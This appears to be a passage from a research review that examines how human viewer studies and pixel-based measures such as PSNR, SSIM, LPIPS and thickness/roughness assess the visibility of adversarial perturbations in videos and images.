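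*Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (2026) protects a video with perturbations that cause obvious purple artefacts if someone later uses it to make a forgery. Forty non-experts watched clean and protected videos without an original for comparison and were asked whether each looked suspicious or fake, not whether they could see a perturbation. They judged 0.8% of the clean videos and 3.26% of the protected ones to be fake, which the study takes as evidence that the perturbations don't noticeably affect quality.

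Both rates are low, but the second is four times the first. In the signal detection model, they give a d′ of about 0.56, which corresponds to a success rate of 65% in a forced choice. The forgeries with purple artefacts in the same test may have led viewers to call only obvious cases "fake". Viewers therefore rarely suspect the perturbed videos, but they may still be able to see the perturbations.

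*Bones of Contention* (2025) tests an attack on action recognizers that receive the positions of a person's joints instead of video frames. The attack alters the movement of a stick figure. Eighty people recruited online took part in the study. In one task, a forced choice, they saw a clean and an altered movement and chose the real one. The study discarded answers given in under eight seconds, because every movement lasted at least that long. It reports similar results for clean and altered movements.

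Viewers may see that two movements differ without knowing which one is real, especially when both are stick figures, so a success rate near 50% would show that the altered movement looks natural but not that the change is invisible. For a one-frame perturbation, asking which video contains a flash of noise would test visibility more directly than asking which video is real.

*Adversarial Video Promotion Against Text-to-Video Retrieval* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViPro, an attack that pushes a video towards the top of the results for chosen search queries. Seventeen people with a background in adversarial attacks viewed 43 groups of videos and chose the stealthiest of three attacks. They picked ViPro in 42.69% of cases and the other two in 39.47% and 17.84%.

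If all 17 viewers judged every group, they made 731 choices, and the top-ranked attack's lead of about three percentage points over the second is no larger than its standard error. The third attack was clearly the easiest to notice. The ranking doesn't show whether viewers could see any of these perturbations, because one attack would rank as the stealthiest even if all three were obvious, and Tian and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for clean videos. It also doesn't show whether viewers would notice a perturbation of the same strength in a single frame, because all three attacks perturbed every frame with ε = 16.

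## Numerical measures of visibility

Many attack papers report a number computed from the pixels instead of testing human viewers. Computing the number costs almost nothing, while *SCOOTER* puts a study with human raters at about £215 per attack. But the number can replace viewers only if it rises and falls with how visible the perturbation is to people.

| Measure | What it gives | What it leaves out |
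|---|---|---|
| Maximum change (ε) | Largest change to any value | How many pixels and frames change |
| Mean absolute perturbation | Average change over all values | Whether the change is concentrated or spread out |
| Number of altered frames | How many frames differ from the original | How much they differ |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | Average squared change on a logarithmic scale (higher means closer) | Where and when the change occurs |
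| SSIM | Match in local brightness, contrast and structure (1 means identical) | Change from frame to frame |
| Learned perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Difference between the features an image network computes for two pictures (lower means closer) | Change from frame to frame |

### How untouched frames dilute a change

PSNR depends on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared pixel changes:

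$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

Suppose every pixel value in one frame of a 32-frame clip changes by 16 levels. The MSE within that frame is 16² = 256. The other 31 frames are unchanged, so the MSE for the whole clip is 256/32 = 8.

| | Altered frame alone | 32-frame clip | 300-frame video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum change | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Mean absolute change | 16 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
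| PSNR | 24.0 dB | 39.1 dB | 48.8 dB |

The altered frame is the same in all three columns, but both averages improve with more untouched footage. A video with a mean change of only half a grey level can still contain a visibly altered frame. In Hwang and colleagues' examples, most viewers noticed a perturbation with ε = 16 when they saw the frame as a still.

Hardly any viewers noticed the perturbation during playback, which is consistent with the low average change. But the average would also be low for a much stronger flash. Changing one frame of a 300-frame video by 64 levels gives a mean change of 0.2 levels and a PSNR of about 37 dB.

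Averaging SSIM over frames causes the same problem. If one frame in 40 had an SSIM of 0 and the rest were untouched, the average would still be 0.975. Mu and colleagues avoid this by summing the SSIM loss over the frames, so the altered frame's loss is not divided by the number of frames.

### Equal pixel changes with unequal scores

SSIM compares the same small window in two pictures, x and y, and averages the results over all windows:

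$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance and σ_xy is the covariance. The constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, keep the result stable in dark or flat areas.

In an image of a plain grey wall where every pixel has a value of 128, brightening every pixel by 16 gives an SSIM of 0.99. Raising a random half of the pixels by 16 and lowering the other half by 16 gives an SSIM of 0.19. The PSNR is 24 dB in both cases.

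Frame-by-frame SSIM scores would therefore suggest that a colour flicker is nearly invisible and fine noise is very conspicuous. Viewers in the study by Hwang and colleagues found the flicker more noticeable than the noise, although the flicker they saw may have been much stronger. Whatever the flicker's strength, SSIM computed on separate frames cannot measure its change over time.

In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 measures on simple patterns whose visibility to people is well established. People are most sensitive to patterns with two to four light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field, while SSIM responds most strongly to finer detail. SSIM scores correlated at only 0.06 with the patterns' visibility. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel is about as fine as a screen can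 show, so SSIM probably overstates its visibility at a normal viewing distance.

LPIPS did better on tests of masking, in which texture hides a faint pattern. With random noise as the mask, its two main versions scored 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.57 for SSIM and 0.47 for PSNR.

Some attack papers acknowledge these weaknesses. *Anti-I2V* (2026) perturbs photos to stop people from turning them into videos. Its method has the lowest SSIM (0.80) and second-lowest PSNR of the six methods compared. *Anti-I2V* argues that both measures reflect human vision poorly and that its colour changes are less noticeable than the scores suggest. This may be true, but rejecting an unfavourable score for this reason requires evidence from human viewers.

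### Thickness and roughness

Pony and colleagues devised two measures for perturbations that shift the colour of whole frames. If δ with the subscripts t and c is the shift in frame t and colour channel c, and T is the number of frames, then

$$\text{thickness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t,c}|,\qquad \text{roughness}=\frac{1}{3T}\sum_{t,c}|\delta_{t+1,c}-\delta_{t,c}|$$

Thickness is the average size of the perturbation, and roughness is the average change in the perturbation from one frame to the next. Both are percentages of the pixel range. Because the perturbation repeats, roughness includes the change from the last frame back to the first.

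Pony and colleagues showed the trade-off between the size of the shifts and their changes over time by computing two perturbations for one video of a person juggling, both of which fooled I3D. They penalised only the size of the shifts for the first perturbation and only their changes over time for the second.

| Penalty on | Thickness | Roughness | Average shift, in grey levels | Average jump, in grey levels |
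|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.97% | 4.84% | 7.6 | 12.3 |
| Change over time | 7.45% | 2.20% | 19.0 | 5.6 |

The developers judged the second perturbation less noticeable, although its average shift is 2.5 times as large. They based this on a single video and knew which version was which. They chose a video that was hard to attack so that the difference would be easy to see. The videos are public, but the developers give no ratings from independent viewers.

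Research on flicker makes their judgement plausible. For a regular wave of frequency f in a video with r frames per second, roughness divided by thickness is about 2 sin(πf/r). At 25 frames per second, the ratios in the table correspond to about 7.6 Hz for the first perturbation and 1.2 Hz for the second. Hammou and colleagues found that people are most sensitive to flicker at 8 Hz, and the first perturbation, which is the thinner one, may have flickered close to that rate. However, real perturbations are not regular waves, and the 8 Hz peak applies to faint flicker on a plain background.

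Roughness is a limited measure of visibility. For a wave of fixed height, it keeps rising up to 12.5 Hz, the fastest flicker possible at 25 frames per second, but human sensitivity to flicker falls above 8 Hz.

Thickness and roughness are also averages, so unchanged frames lower them. Shifting one frame in 90 by half the pixel range gives a thickness of 0.56% and a roughness of 1.11%. Both are lower than for either juggling perturbation, even though the whole picture would jump by 128 grey levels. The penalties that Pony and colleagues use during optimisation guard better against such large, brief shifts, because they square the shifts and penalise sudden reversals.

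### Few altered frames or no abrupt ones

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should alter few frames. Wei and colleagues argue for altering as few as possible, both to make the perturbation harder to perceive and to save computation. Mu and colleagues warn that altering every frame may make the attack visible. Pony and colleagues consider sparse changes undesirable, because an isolated change looks unnatural to viewers and to detectors that examine single images, whereas gradual colour shifts resemble changes in lighting.

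The juggling example doesn't resolve this question, because both of its perturbations cover the whole clip and differ in smoothness rather than sparsity.

Whether spreading a perturbation over more frames makes it less visible probably depends on the type of perturbation. A colour shift confined to one frame makes the whole picture flash, so spreading it over neighbouring frames should make it less noticeable. Fine noise in a single frame is hard to notice during playback, at least at ε up to 16, so repeating it in every frame would probably make it easier to see.

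Confining a perturbation to fewer frames usually means making it stronger, as Wei and colleagues' results on UCF101 show. A fair test of visibility would therefore show the same viewers a sparse and a smooth perturbation that fool the same network equally often. Numerical measures can't replace that test because proponents of each attack prefer the measure that favours it, such as the number of altered frames for a one-frame perturbation or roughness for a slow colour drift.

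### SCOOTER's ratings of altered images

*SCOOTER* offers the most thorough check of computed measures against human judgement, although only for still images. Its main study had 346 participants, recruited online, who first passed tests for colour blindness and understanding of the task. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real) without seeing the originals, which produced 34,600 ratings in total. Six further images were attention checks.

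The study counts an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2 points. The researchers based this margin on how much the ratings of real photographs varied in their first three experiments. The attack must also pass an equivalence test, which requires evidence that the difference lies within the margin. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small or careless study can easily miss one. Hwang and colleagues set no margin when they compared detection rates with false-alarm rates.

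The six attacks alter colours or use an image generator to modify the picture, with no limit ε on how much each pixel can change. All of them failed the test by a wide margin.

| Attack | Images on which it fooled the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
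| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |

The attack with the highest success rate was also the easiest to spot, and the one with the lowest was the hardest. *SCOOTER* concludes that success and imperceptibility do not correlate. In its figures, the rank correlation between success rate and gap is 0.71, which might indicate a trade-off, but with six attacks this could be chance.

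Computed measures did not reproduce the viewers' ranking. A score combining eight of them ranked NCF first. *SCOOTER* also compared 15 measures with the ratings of individual images. TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, did best overall, but its correlation with the ratings rarely exceeded 0.3 and was slightly negative for cAdv. SemanticAdv was the attack on which most measures did fairly well, but SSIM came last on it, with a correlation of 0.07.

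Some of these correlations are low partly because the ratings are noisy. The NCF images received fewer than two ratings each on average, so one person's opinion could decide an image's score. Noisy ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the AdvPP images received about ten ratings each and their best correlation was still only 0.10.

*SCOOTER* also tested OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o as a cheap substitute for participants. The model gave negative ratings to about 90% of the altered images from each of four attacks, but to only 29% of those from AdvPP. It was therefore least useful for the subtlest attack.

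### Why still images don't settle the question

Participants in *SCOOTER* spent an average of 6.8 seconds on each image, about 200 times as long as a video frame stays on screen. Hwang and colleagues' test shows that playback can hide a perturbation that is obvious in a still.

A perturbation that is hard to see in any single frame can also become visible during playback. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024) point out in *IOI* that applying an image attack to each frame separately makes a video flicker noticeably. Rating frames separately would not capture this flicker, and neither would PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS.

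The kind of change differs too. The network in *SCOOTER*'s main study had been trained to resist small pixel changes, so attacks needed larger ones to succeed. The failure of recolouring attacks on that network is therefore weak evidence about faint noise in one frame of a video.

### Checking the measures against viewers of perturbed video

Shumitskaya and colleagues compared the measures with the judgments of people who watched perturbed video. Their attacks raise the scores given by a network that rates picture quality. They altered every frame of 12 three-second videos and adjusted the attacks so that each raised the network's score by about the same amount. In an online test, 685 people watched pairs of videos and chose the better-looking one, giving 8,220 answers. The last column below shows a score calculated from these choices, with higher meaning better-looking.

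| Attack | SSIM | PSNR | LPIPS | Viewers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.941 | 34.3 dB | 0.098 | 2.97 |
| NVW | 0.871 | 33.4 dB | 0.178 | 2.16 |
| Korhonen | 0.855 | 33.0 dB | 0.204 | 2.06 |
| FGSM | 0.859 | 33.1 dB | 0.195 | 1.95 |
| AdvJND | 0.848 | 34.5 dB | 0.153 | 1.76 |
| FACPA | 0.887 | 32.9 dB | 0.207 | 0.87 |
| UAP | 0.809 | 29.8 dB | 0.301 | 0.19 |

SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS all rank UAP, a universal perturbation, last for appearance, as viewers do. SSIM and LPIPS also match the viewers in ranking IOI first. The measures can be badly wrong about other perturbations. SSIM ranks FACPA second, while viewers put it second to last, and PSNR ranks AdvJND first, while viewers put it fifth. The rank correlation with the viewers' scores is 0.61 for SSIM and PSNR and 0.75 for LPIPS.

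These measures can therefore identify a very poor attack but are unreliable for comparing attacks of similar quality. The test doesn't show which perturbations are invisible, because choosing the better-looking video is a different task from detecting a change. It also didn't include a video with only one altered frame, where dilution would affect the averages most.

Measures that model human vision over time would be better suited to single-frame perturbations. Of the video measures that Hammou and colleagues tested, only FovVideoVDP and ColorVideoVDP predicted people's sensitivity to flicker. Most of the others use no more than a couple of frames at once, too few to distinguish slow flicker from fast. However, predicting whether people will see a regular flicker on a plain background is easier than predicting whether they will notice one noisy frame in a moving scene. Researchers could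 test whether the two measures can do the latter by running them on the 48 videos that viewers judged in Hwang and colleagues' study, along with videos containing stronger perturbations that viewers do notice.
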